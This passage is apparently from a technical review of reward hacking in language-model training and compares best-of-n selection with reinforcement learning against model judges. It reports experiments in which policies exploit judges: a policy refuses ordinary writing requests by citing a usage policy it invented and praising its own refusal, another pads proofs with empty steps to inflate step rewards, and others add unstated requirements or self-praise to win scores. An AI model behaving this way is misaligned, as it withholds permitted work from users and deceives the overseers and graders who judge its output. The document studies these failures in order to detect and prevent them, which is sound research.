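A real training run may never reach the exploit, because it learns only from the answers it samples. Sampling ten million answers from the starting policy would have about a 1% chance of producing the exploit even once. Training reaches the exploit only if scores rise as the policy's answers move toward it.

For example, the exploit might consist of nine features, such as a confident tone, a particular layout and a claim to have checked the result. If each appears independently in one answer in ten, all nine appear together in one answer in a billion. If each feature also raises the score a little by itself, training can reinforce them separately. Once each appears in half the answers, all nine appear together in one answer in 512. Best-of-1,000 still samples from the original policy, so it would usually find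 no answer with more than five of the nine. But if the judge rewarded only the complete set, training would have nothing to reinforce and would almost certainly miss the exploit too.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) measures how often a policy has to encounter an exploit before training makes it common. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, using language models to judge whether its answers matched the reference. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone bracket or a bare claim to be correct. For each of 14 such patterns, the researchers calculated the exposure, which is the expected number of rewarded exploits per training step. They multiplied the rate at which the starting policy wrote the pattern by the rate at which the judge accepted it and by the 256 answers in each step.

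On its own, the policy almost never wrote these patterns. In one run it wrote 5 of them in 76,800 answers and exploited none. The researchers therefore mixed the patterns into the policy's fine-tuning data in controlled amounts. The policy went on to exploit the judge in 12 of the 33 main runs that started this way, and in all 12 the first pattern to spread was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often spread first in only six. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 spread in these runs, which lasted 300 steps.

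All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the policy had solved only once or twice in eight tries. On these problems, an accepted exploit is often the only answer in its group to earn a reward, and GRPO's normalisation then gives it an advantage about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems.

The original exploit in the running example would have an exposure of about 0.26 with 256 answers per step. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, patterns began to spread rapidly after earning between 234 and 804 rewards. At 0.26 rewards per step, reaching the lower figure would take about 900 steps, so a run of 300 steps would probably not amplify the exploit, but a longer run might. This is only a rough guide, since the experiments used one small policy and patterns the researchers already knew about.

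Exploits also seem to spread sooner when they often accompany good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge by adding a bonus for a feature such as self-praise or certain words. In six of eight settings, exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. It began earlier when the feature was relatively more common in good answers than in bad ones at the start of training, presumably because rewarding good answers then spread the feature too. The other two settings showed no exploitation, which the researchers attribute to the behaviour being rare.

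### Policies that fooled the gold judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, policies trained with reasoning judges achieved high gold scores through exploitation.

Liu, Yu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. It rated answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its ratings. Some of these judges gave a rating immediately. Others reasoned first, and most of those had learned to reason by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning. The researchers then trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. In the table, an agreement of 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

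| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' scores from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitating the gold judge | 86.0 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning, after imitating the gold judge | 85.9 | Became very high |
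| 8B, reasoning, after imitating the gold judge | 89.3 | Became very high |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set did not predict the outcome of training against it. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge less often than the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning, yet policies trained against the smaller judge scored far higher. Adding rubrics (prompt-specific lists of criteria) raised agreement but did not prevent the collapse. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak.

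The researchers read the output of a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that it had stopped doing the tasks. It refused ordinary writing requests, citing a usage policy it had made up to forbid them, and added an assessment that praised the refusal. It did this consistently across more than 100 examples. The gold judge accepted the invented usage policy and gave these answers high marks.

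The judges' instructions already warned against answers written to win a high score, because the researchers had seen such answers in earlier trials. They rewrote the instructions several more times to target this particular strategy, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative writing questions, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on its difficult prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts. This policy added requirements that the user had not stated and then met them, which made the competing answer look incomplete. Policies trained from Qwen models did not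 do as well on Arena-Hard.

Judges trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning probably also inherited its mistakes, which would explain the table. A policy that learned to exploit such a judge would then exploit the gold judge too, while exploits of the other judges did not carry over. The late rise in gold scores under reasoning judges is not evidence of better answers, so it does not count against the results of Raychev and colleagues, who mostly found reasoning judges worse for training.

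### Blind spots that judges share

A second judge is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, show how easily several judges can share a mistake. They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or admit ignorance. An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

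One judge, set to a strict threshold, rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. The Llama model trained with this judge then declined to name 98% of the former capitals it could name before training, on questions that were not in its training set. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had declined, so training had not erased most of these answers.

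Overall accuracy and refusal rate looked normal compared with training on equally strict random rejections, because the model refused less often on other subjects. Using more judges did not help either. When one of four judges from different laboratories rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. Training on a majority vote of five judges made the two models refuse questions about 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known.

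Judges can also share a blind spot because they follow the same instructions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on medical questions, using gpt-oss-120b to mark each answer against a rubric. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared the trained policy with the starting policy. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

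The rubrics explain much of this. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 9% to errors or other faults. The trained policy wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The panel rated its answers as more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. A more capable judge would not have fixed this, because the judge was already applying the rubric more or less correctly.

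### Padding answers with empty steps

Process reward models give a policy another way to raise its score. They often help to choose among finished solutions from a policy that has not adapted to the judge. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tested whether they also help during training on mathematics problems. The policy, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, received a reward for a correct final answer plus the sum of the judge's scores for its steps.

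The policy learned to write more steps, some containing only a single word or an emoji. The judge still gave these steps small positive scores, such as 0.12, which added up over hundreds of steps. One padded solution received a total reward of 146, although a correct answer was worth only 5 and each step at most 1. The judge's training may have contributed, because its labels counted a step as correct if any of eight attempts to continue from there reached the right answer. An empty step after sound work could still meet that test.

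The researchers proposed two changes to the reward. Let rₖ be the judge's score for step k of a solution with K steps. *Clip* replaces it with

min(rₖ − η, 0),

where η is a threshold. A step that scores above the threshold earns nothing, and a step below it loses something. The total can never exceed zero, so the policy cannot raise it by adding steps.

*Delta* replaces each score with its difference from the next one:

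- rₖ − rₖ₊₁ for every step before the last two
- rₖ for the second-to-last step
- 0 for the last step.

When we add these up, every score except the first cancels, so the total is r₁ however many steps the solution has. From any later step k before the last, the remaining process reward is rₖ, so a step gets credit only for its own quality.

Suppose three useful steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and the policy adds three empty steps that score 0.2 each. The ordinary sum of the scores rises from 2.6 to 3.2. With Clip and η = 0.5, the total falls from 0 to −0.9, and with Delta it stays at 0.9. Padding therefore no longer raises the total under either method, although the judge itself is no better.

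| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Correct answers and raw step scores, after one pass through the data | 11.2% |
| Correct answers and Clip | 30.3% |
| Correct answers and Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answers, Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

The changes prevented the collapse, but the repaired judge added little to what the exact check achieved alone. Across six models, the gain over the exact check ranged from −0.4 to 0.9 percentage points when each model gave its most probable answer, and from 0.4 to 1.8 points when it sampled. The experiment supports DeepSeek's complaint about reward hacking with process reward models, but not its claim that such hacking is inevitable. On tasks with an exact checker, a process reward model seems to offer little benefit for the risk.

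### Checks to run during training

A developer should first plot the training judge's score against an independent measure. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rubric Dropout* while training an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions. GPT-4o-mini scored every training answer against a rubric. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, which made it too expensive for training but not for occasional checks.

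Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. The warning sign is this divergence rather than the size of the gap at any one time. One judge may simply be more generous, but a constant difference in generosity cannot make one score fall while the other rises.

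Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a more sensitive version for rubrics. At each checkpoint, the developer measures the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that a panel of stronger judges unanimously rejects. A rising share means that more of what the policy is learning exploits the training judge's mistakes. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions, while with gpt-oss-120b it stayed between 15% and 21%.

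Next, the developer can compare the trained policy with best-of-n at the same average score from the training judge. In the running example, best-of-24 averages 0.90 and is right 97% of the time. A trained policy could also average 0.90 without ever being right, by giving the exploit 86% of the time and an ordinary wrong answer the other 14%. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found similar gold scores for the two methods at equal judge scores, so if the trained policy is right much less often than best-of-n, this suggests that training has found errors in the judge that selection missed.

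Sometimes the trained policy scores higher than best-of-n can at any practical n, which rules out a matched comparison. If only one in a billion of the starting policy's answers contains the exploit, best-of-n in the running example levels off at 0.90. A trained policy that averages 0.95 must be doing something the starting policy almost never did. On a real task this could be a genuine improvement, so the developer has to read the answers to find out.

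Reading samples is quick and often enough to show whether the policy is exploiting its judge. If one answer in ten contains an exploit, 30 random answers include at least one 96% of the time. If the rate is one in 100, it takes about 300 answers to be as sure. The developer should also read the highest-scoring answers, where exploits appear first, and track simple statistics such as length, number of steps and refusals. The number of steps would have revealed the padding in Gao, Xu and colleagues' experiment, and the number of refusals would have revealed the policy that invented rules. The developer should count refusals by subject, because the total looked normal in Yue and Vance's experiment. For runs with too many samples to read, Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that searches training logs for signs of exploitation.

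The last check is to use an exact checker or people. Even for open-ended work, a developer can mix in some prompts with known answers and keep the results out of training. For the other prompts, people can compare the two policies' answers without knowing which policy wrote which or seeing the rubric. This is slow and expensive, but it is the only one of these checks that does not depend on a model's judgment. The others would miss a mistake shared by every available judge. Benchmarks scored by a model are no substitute. Wang, Hao and colleagues trained one policy with a judge that rewarded self-praise. It scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bias, but it scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard, which is judged by a model (10.5 compared with 8.5).

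### Ensembles and KL penalties

A common way to protect training is to score each answer with several judges and distrust answers the judges disagree on. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

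Suppose four judges give an exploit 1.0 and the fifth gives it 0.6, while all five give a correct answer 0.9. The exploit has the higher average, 0.92, but the correct answer has the higher minimum. If all five judges gave the exploit 1.0, no way of combining their scores would help.

The experiment repeated Gao, Schulman and Hilton's design with open models and, in some runs, wrong labels on a quarter of the comparisons. When best-of-n used the lowest score from several judges, or penalised variance between their scores, the gold judge's scores did not decline up to 12,500 samples. In training, the same two methods reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of weight 0.01, which did not noticeably reduce performance. With a single judge and noisy labels, preventing the decline required a KL penalty of weight 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

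These results show that an ensemble can remove errors that vary with the random seed. They provide little evidence about errors that come from the shared data or base model. Yue and Vance's five judges made the same mistake despite coming from different developers. Before relying on an ensemble, a developer should therefore check how often its members are wrong about the same answers.

The evidence for KL penalties on their own is weaker. The 2022 study found that a penalty improved the gold score no more than stopping early did. Liu, Yu and colleagues tried weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with their largest non-reasoning judge, and the policy exploited the judge at every one. Gao, Xu and colleagues list a penalty of 0.1 in their setup, but their policy still learned to pad. Yue and Vance used 0.2, and their policy still gave up a category of questions.

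The running example suggests why a penalty can fail completely in one experiment and work in another. With the one-in-a-billion exploit, the optimal policy switches from correct answers to exploits when β falls below about 0.005, so a penalty weight of 0.004 does almost nothing to prevent exploits, while 0.01 prevents almost all of them. If the exploit outscored a correct answer by 0.5 instead of 0.1, the policy would switch at about 0.026. A developer who does not know about the exploit cannot calculate this threshold, and a penalty large enough to be safe may also prevent useful learning. Penalty weights are also not comparable across studies that scale their rewards differently.

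Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained summarisation models with DPO and two similar methods at seven penalty strengths. As the penalty became weaker, GPT-4 chose the trained models' summaries more often and then less often. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline, so the models were exploiting more than a preference for long summaries.

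### Early stopping

Stopping training at the right time is simple and works well if the developer has a trustworthy measure. Many of the models that Rafailov and colleagues trained with weaker penalties did best after a quarter of the first pass through the data. On science questions, Yang and colleagues' stronger judge gave their 8-billion-parameter policy a score that peaked at 67.5% but averaged 50.4% between steps 400 and 600.

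Yang and colleagues' remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no one criterion is sure to count toward the reward. Leaving out about half the criteria raised the average late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. It raised the peak only from 67.5% to 69.8%, and on medical questions the peaks were nearly equal. A developer who could identify the peak would do better to stop there without the remedy than to keep training with it. The remedy is more useful when frequent checks are impractical.

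The training judge's own score does not show when to stop. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, it was highest at or very near the end. They propose a signal that needs no judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer calculates the average, per token, of

ln π(answer | prompt) − ln π(answer | prompt and rubric).

This measure is normally negative, because the answers are more probable when the policy can see the rubric. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers unprompted. In the four runs, it correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of them. With the weak judge, it levelled off or reversed in the middle of training, as the panel's scores did. It cannot reveal faults in the rubric, because its ideal is an answer written to the rubric.

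Early stopping also fails when the measure used to decide when to stop shares the judge's blind spot. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' study, the gold judge's scores rose until the end of training, so a developer who waited for them to fall would have kept the policy that refused to do the work.

### Repairing or replacing the judge

Blocking a known exploit may delay exploitation very little. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, but the policy exploited a different pattern, the same one it had exploited without the rule. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited before, and the policy started exploiting another only 10 and 20 steps later than it had started exploiting the first.

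A better judge helps more. With gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, Mahmoud and colleagues counted about a seventh as many wrongly credited criteria as with GPT-4o-mini. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.69 between a judge's initial accuracy and how deeply policies eventually exploited it. With only 12 combinations of judge and policy, the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.94 to −0.14. Defects in the rubric have to be fixed in the rubric itself, and *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for finding and fixing them before training starts.

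Retraining the judge on the policy's newest answers is the most direct way to address exploits that were missing from its training data. DeepSeekMath-V2 did this with its proof verifier between rounds, and the resulting system wrote proofs that mathematicians accepted. But the project did not report a comparison with a fixed verifier, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not test the formula they predicted for repeated retraining. Liu, Yu and colleagues mention training the judge on adversarial answers only as future work. Retraining also needs correct labels for the new answers. The labels in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment came from gpt-oss-120b, which would have marked the refusals as excellent, so a retrained judge would have learned to reward them more reliably.

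## Weighing costs and combining the methods

Training is a large one-time expense, while best-of-n makes every query more expensive. Which is cheaper depends on how many queries the policy will answer before the developer replaces it.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a training run makes 1,000 updates and samples 1,024 answers for each one. It generates about 1.02 million answers and calls the judge as many times. Afterwards the trained policy writes one answer per query, while best-of-16 writes 15 more than that. Best-of-16 has therefore used as many extra generations as the training run after

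1,024,000 / 15 ≈ 68,000 queries.

This figure assumes that best-of-16 is as good as the trained policy, that all answers are equally long, and that only generation costs anything. To drop the last assumption, we can measure every cost in units of one generated answer. If computing the gradient for an answer costs t, a judge call costs j, and making the user wait for best-of-16 costs w, the two options cost the same after

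1,024,000 · (1 + t + j) / (15 + 16j + w) queries.

Training on an answer takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as generating it, which suggests t = 3. The extra time is usually smaller, because a chip can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once but has to generate them one by one. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) calls sampling the main bottleneck in this kind of training. The table gives the break-even point for both extremes, with w = 0.

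| Cost of a judge call | Gradients cost nothing | Gradients cost 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68,000 | 273,000 |
| 1 (as much as an answer) | 66,000 | 165,000 |
| 10 (a judge that reasons at length) | 64,000 | 82,000 |

A judge that uses a lot of compute adds to the compute for both options, so it hardly moves the break-even point unless gradients also use a lot. In that case it moves the point a long way, because judging uses far more compute than the gradients. It also makes selection very compute-intensive in absolute terms. With j = 10, each best-of-16 query uses as much compute as 176 plain answers.

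Using the judge directly makes users wait longer, which favours training. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, note that a program can generate the samples in parallel, so with enough hardware the user waits only for the slowest answer and the judge. A reasoning judge can still double or triple the wait, and the user can't start reading until the judge has finished. If avoiding the wait is worth 15 generations per query, the first figure in the table halves to 34,000. For jobs that run overnight, w is close to zero. Some applications also need a predictable delay. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) says that varying n from query to query is unsuitable for real-time robot control.

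The choice of n matters as much as any of these costs. The simplest version of the calculation gives 341,000 queries if the trained policy is only as good as best-of-4, and 16,000 if it is as good as best-of-64. A developer who needs three runs to find good settings has to triple the result. At 1,000 queries a day, 273,000 queries take nine months, and by then a better starting policy may be available.

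### A measured example from image generation

Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, timed both methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model. The trained policy was a public version of the model trained by reinforcement learning on an object detector's verdicts. The original and trained versions both take 1.75 seconds to generate an image. For best-of-16, a vision-language model picked one of 16 images from the original model, and the judging took only 0.04 seconds per image.

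Best-of-16 took 28.7 seconds per prompt, so training breaks even after about 134,000 prompts for every 1,000 GPU-hours it uses. The owner of the training code puts the actual run at about 2,000 GPU-hours, so its break-even point is 267,000 prompts. A newer training method needs only about 90 hours on faster chips, which lowers the break-even point to about 36,000 prompts.

But the trained model was more accurate. On 398 new prompts, people judged 75.9% of its images correct, compared with 70.4% for best-of-16. The whole gap came from the 79 prompts that specified a position, such as one object to the left of another, where best-of-16 was 37 points behind. On the other 319 it was 2 points ahead, which is within the margin of error. A person looking through eight of the original model's images for each position prompt found a correct one for only 52% of the prompts, while a single image from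 the trained model was correct for 92%. A break-even calculation is not useful for prompts like these, because no practical n gives the same quality.

The study also provides some evidence for claim (b), that one answer from the trained policy beats best-of-n with the same judge. On 258 prompts about objects the detector could recognise, the image it picked from 16 was correct 43.2% of the time, while a single image from the trained model was correct 54.6% of the time. Picking from 32 images still gave a lower rate than the trained model's. In this comparison, an image counted as correct if it passed two automatic evaluators, one of which was itself a detector and probably favoured the trained model. In the main comparison, the trained model led by 10.8 points under that evaluator, about twice its lead with human raters, and had no lead under the other evaluator, a vision-language model.

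### Training a policy to imitate best-of-n

A developer who likes the answers from best-of-n but not the compute needed to generate them can train a policy to give similar answers in one attempt. Two methods for this, BOND and BoNBoN, use the fact that best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u by n·uⁿ⁻¹.

BOND adjusts the policy π to minimise

(1 − λ) · KL(πₙ‖π) + λ · KL(π‖πₙ),

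where πₙ is the best-of-n policy and λ is usually 0.5. To reduce the first term, the policy imitates answers that won a best-of-n selection. The second term amounts to reinforcement learning with ln u as the reward. We can see this by writing uⁿ⁻¹ as exp((n − 1) · ln u), which turns πₙ into the optimum of the penalised objective for a reward of ln u and β = 1/(n − 1). Imitating best-of-16 is therefore like training with β = 0.067.

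This reward discourages bad answers more than it encourages excellent ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 10th adds 2.3 to the reward, while moving from the median to the top adds only 0.69. The reward also depends only on rank, so an answer that scores far above the rest gets the same reward as one that narrowly ranks first. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both properties make the judge harder to exploit. Neither property helps if the judge ranks an exploit first and n is large.

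Sampling from best-of-n is slow when n is large, so BOND can work in rounds, each training the policy to imitate the better of two answers from the previous round's policy. The best of two best-of-2 answers is a best-of-4 answer, so if the imitation is perfect, ten rounds give best-of-1,024. The practical version, J-BOND, needs only three samples per prompt at each step, two from a slowly updated copy of the policy and one from the policy itself. The policy learns to imitate the better of the copy's two answers and is penalized if its own answer is worse than both.

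A developer who works in rounds can leave n open at the start but must decide when to stop. In the running example, the policy would be right 97% of the time after five rounds and 36% of the time after ten.

With the language model Gemma 7B, J-BOND got a higher score from the judge at a given KL divergence than ordinary reinforcement learning did at any of four penalty strengths. It also did better on GSM8K, scoring 54.2% to 45.4%, although its lead on the harder MATH problems was only 1.2 points. These figures come from each method's best checkpoints.

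BoNBoN, by Gui and colleagues, samples n answers to each prompt once, before training, and keeps the best and the worst. It then minimises

α · [−ln π(best)] + (1 − α) · [ln(π(best)/π(worst)) − ln(π₀(best)/π₀(worst)) − c]²,

where c = (n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)).

The first part trains the policy to imitate the winning answers. The second trains it to raise the log-odds of the best answer over the worst by c, the average amount by which best-of-n raises them (18.15 for n = 8). Neither part works well alone. Imitation alone barely improved on the starting policy. With only the second part, a policy can make both answers less likely as long as the worst one falls further, and in practice the lost probability tended to go to very long answers.

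With a single sample, a policy trained with BoNBoN kept about nine-tenths of the possible gain from best-of-8 sampling. In a dialogue task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, its answer beat one from the starting policy about 85% of the time. Best-of-8 can win at most 89% of the time, and the starting policy would win 50% against itself. The same reward model chose the training answers and decided the comparisons, so the win rate measures how well the policy imitates best-of-8, not how good its answers are.

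BoNBoN also requires many generations before training: eight answers to each of about 107,000 dialogue prompts, or about 854,000 in total. Best-of-8 generates seven extra answers per query, so it would take about 122,000 queries to generate that many extra answers. BoNBoN's training then took only about three hours on six GPUs.

### Selecting from a trained policy

A developer can also train a policy and then apply best-of-n to its answers. In the running example, the policy trained with β = 0.3 is right 64.6% of the time, and best-of-4 from this policy is right 96.7% of the time. This is almost as often as best-of-24 from the starting policy, which uses six times as many samples per query.

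With a more heavily trained policy, using the same judge again to select among samples can make results worse. The policy trained with β = 0.1 is right 97.7% of the time and gives the exploit 1.3% of the time. Best-of-16 from this policy returns the exploit 19% of the time, because training has made it common enough to turn up among 16 samples. With a second judge that ranks the exploit below correct answers, best-of-16 would be right almost every time. In Bhatnagar's experiment, which used different judges for training and selection, best-of-16 raised the trained model's accuracy from 68.0% to 77.8% on the automatic evaluators.

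Even with a perfect judge, training can reduce the benefit of selection by making a policy's answers more alike. Suppose the starting policy solves each of ten problems 10% of the time, and training produces a policy that always solves six of them and never solves the other four. A single answer from the trained policy is right 60% of the time instead of 10%, but drawing more samples from it doesn't help. With a perfect judge, best-of-9 from the starting policy is right 61% of the time, and best-of-64 more than 99%.

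The usual measure of this effect is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, which is also the accuracy of best-of-k with a perfect judge. Bagirov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding each program for the share of tests it passed. On CodeContests problems, pass@1 rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but pass@128 fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. The model had become more confident, and it almost never wrote some correct programs that it used to write occasionally.

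### Training for the selection step

One remedy is to include the selection step in training. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote 32 answers to each mathematics problem, a judge picked one, and the reward depended on whether that answer was correct. The policy lost reward when the judge picked a wrong answer, so training discouraged wrong answers that the judge was likely to pick.

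Training the policy with the same judge that would later select its answers raised best-of-32 accuracy on MATH from 26.8% to 30.8%. Versions that used the true reward to pick the answer during training helped less, so using the same judge mattered. Single-answer accuracy also rose, from 22% to 26%. Selection therefore added 4.8 points both before and after training, so the gain seems to come from better answers in general rather than ones better suited to selection.

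In programming, where tests can pick the correct answer, a related method raised pass@16 on the HumanEval benchmark from 61.6% to 67.1%. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%.

In October 2025, Bagirov and colleagues extended this approach to max@k, the expected highest score among k answers. It equals pass@k when scores are only 0 or 1, but it also works with partial scores, such as the share of tests passed. To train for it, the program samples a group of answers and finds the highest score in each subset of size k. An answer's new reward is proportional to the average of these highest scores over the subsets that contain it.

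Suppose four programs pass 100%, 50%, 20% and 0% of the tests, and k = 2. The table gives each program's advantage under the ordinary reward and under the new one.

| Tests passed | Ordinary advantage | New reward | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +0.58 | 1.00 | +0.30 |
| 50% | +0.08 | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| 20% | −0.23 | 0.57 | −0.13 |
| 0% | −0.43 | 0.57 | −0.13 |

The new reward no longer encourages the mediocre program, because it rarely beats the other program in its pair by much. The program that fails every test does no worse than the one that passes 20%. The policy can therefore keep trying approaches that usually fail, provided they sometimes succeed.

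The results below give the average share of tests passed, first by a single program and then by the best of 128. All training runs reused each batch of programs for three rounds of updates.

| Training | CodeContests, one | CodeContests, best of 128 | LiveCodeBench, one | LiveCodeBench, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 71.0% | 26.6% | 59.8% |
| Ordinary, one pass through the data | 40.1% | 70.1% | 34.3% | 60.8% |
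| Ordinary, four passes | 40.4% | 70.3% | 34.7% | 62.7% |
| max@k, one pass | 37.0% | 71.8% | 33.8% | 61.6% |

Training for max@k improved both measures on both benchmarks, but its advantage over ordinary training at 128 samples was only one or two points. Four passes of ordinary training did even better on LiveCodeBench. The case for max@k was stronger on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, where the best-of-128 score rose from 61.9% to 71.0%.

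Optimising for many attempts can also make a single attempt worse. In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model for pass@8. Averaged over five runs, pass@8 rose by 1.65 percentage points, but pass@1 fell by 2.40.

The paper explains this using the gradient of pass@k. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the gradient is that of p multiplied by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. With k = 8, this multiplier is about 7.5 for a problem that the policy solves 1% of the time, 0.06 at 50% and less than a millionth at 90%. Pass@1 and pass@8 therefore push the policy in the same direction on any single problem, but pass@8 training concentrates on the hardest problems. Because the policy uses the same parameters for every problem, improving on the hardest can undo skills it needs for easier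 ones.

Newer methods are designed to avoid this trade-off. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a model to maximise the logarithm of its success probability, which combines pass@k for all values of k. This method outperformed an earlier pass@k method at every k tested, including k = 16, which the earlier method optimised directly. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes using advantages that average to zero to make max@k training more stable.

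### Choosing a method

Cost matters only when choosing among methods that would work, and selection works only if the starting policy sometimes gives good answers. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves a version of this for a judge that makes no mistakes. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and some better policy never gives any answer more than M times as often as the starting policy does. Best-of-n then comes within ε of the better policy's average score once n reaches 2M · ln(1/ε), which is about 920 samples for M = 100 and ε = 0.01.

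Picking the highest-scoring sample with an imperfect judge works only if the highest scores belong mostly to correct answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that wrong answers can dominate the top scores even when their average score is lower. For example, suppose scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for wrong ones. A wrong answer is then about 17 times as likely as a correct one to score above 4, so drawing more samples eventually makes the selected answer more likely to be wrong.

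Logged answers can help set n. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes picking the n whose improvement over the starting policy has the highest lower confidence bound. This protects against choosing an n that makes answers worse.

The table lists conditions that a developer can check before choosing a method. If the conditions favor different methods, the developer should first rule out any method that cannot work and then compare the costs of the rest.

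| Condition | Method favoured | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's model does the task well | Use it directly, or train a smaller model to imitate it | The smaller model copies its mistakes |
| The judge's model does the task badly but ranks answers well | Best-of-n, or training on its scores | The ranking fails on unfamiliar answers |
| The starting policy sometimes gives good answers | Best-of-n first, then training if there are enough queries | Too large an n, or too much training, favours exploits |
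| The starting policy almost never gives good answers | Imitate good answers or train on easier problems first | Exploits turn up before correct answers do |
| Scores for unfinished answers are reliable | Guided search, especially for long answers | One early mistake by the judge can discard the right solution |
| Scores for unfinished answers are unreliable | Score only finished answers | Long answers that fail early waste computation |
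| Queries are few, or the starting policy will soon change | Best-of-n | Higher cost and delay on every query |
| Queries are many and the task is stable | Reinforcement learning, or imitation of best-of-n | Exploits become part of the policy, and answers may become less varied |
| An independent check of true quality is available | Training with regular checks, then selection with a different judge if it helps | The check covers too few kinds of task |
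| No independent check is available | Best-of-n with a small n, or light training, with people reading samples | Exploitation goes unnoticed |
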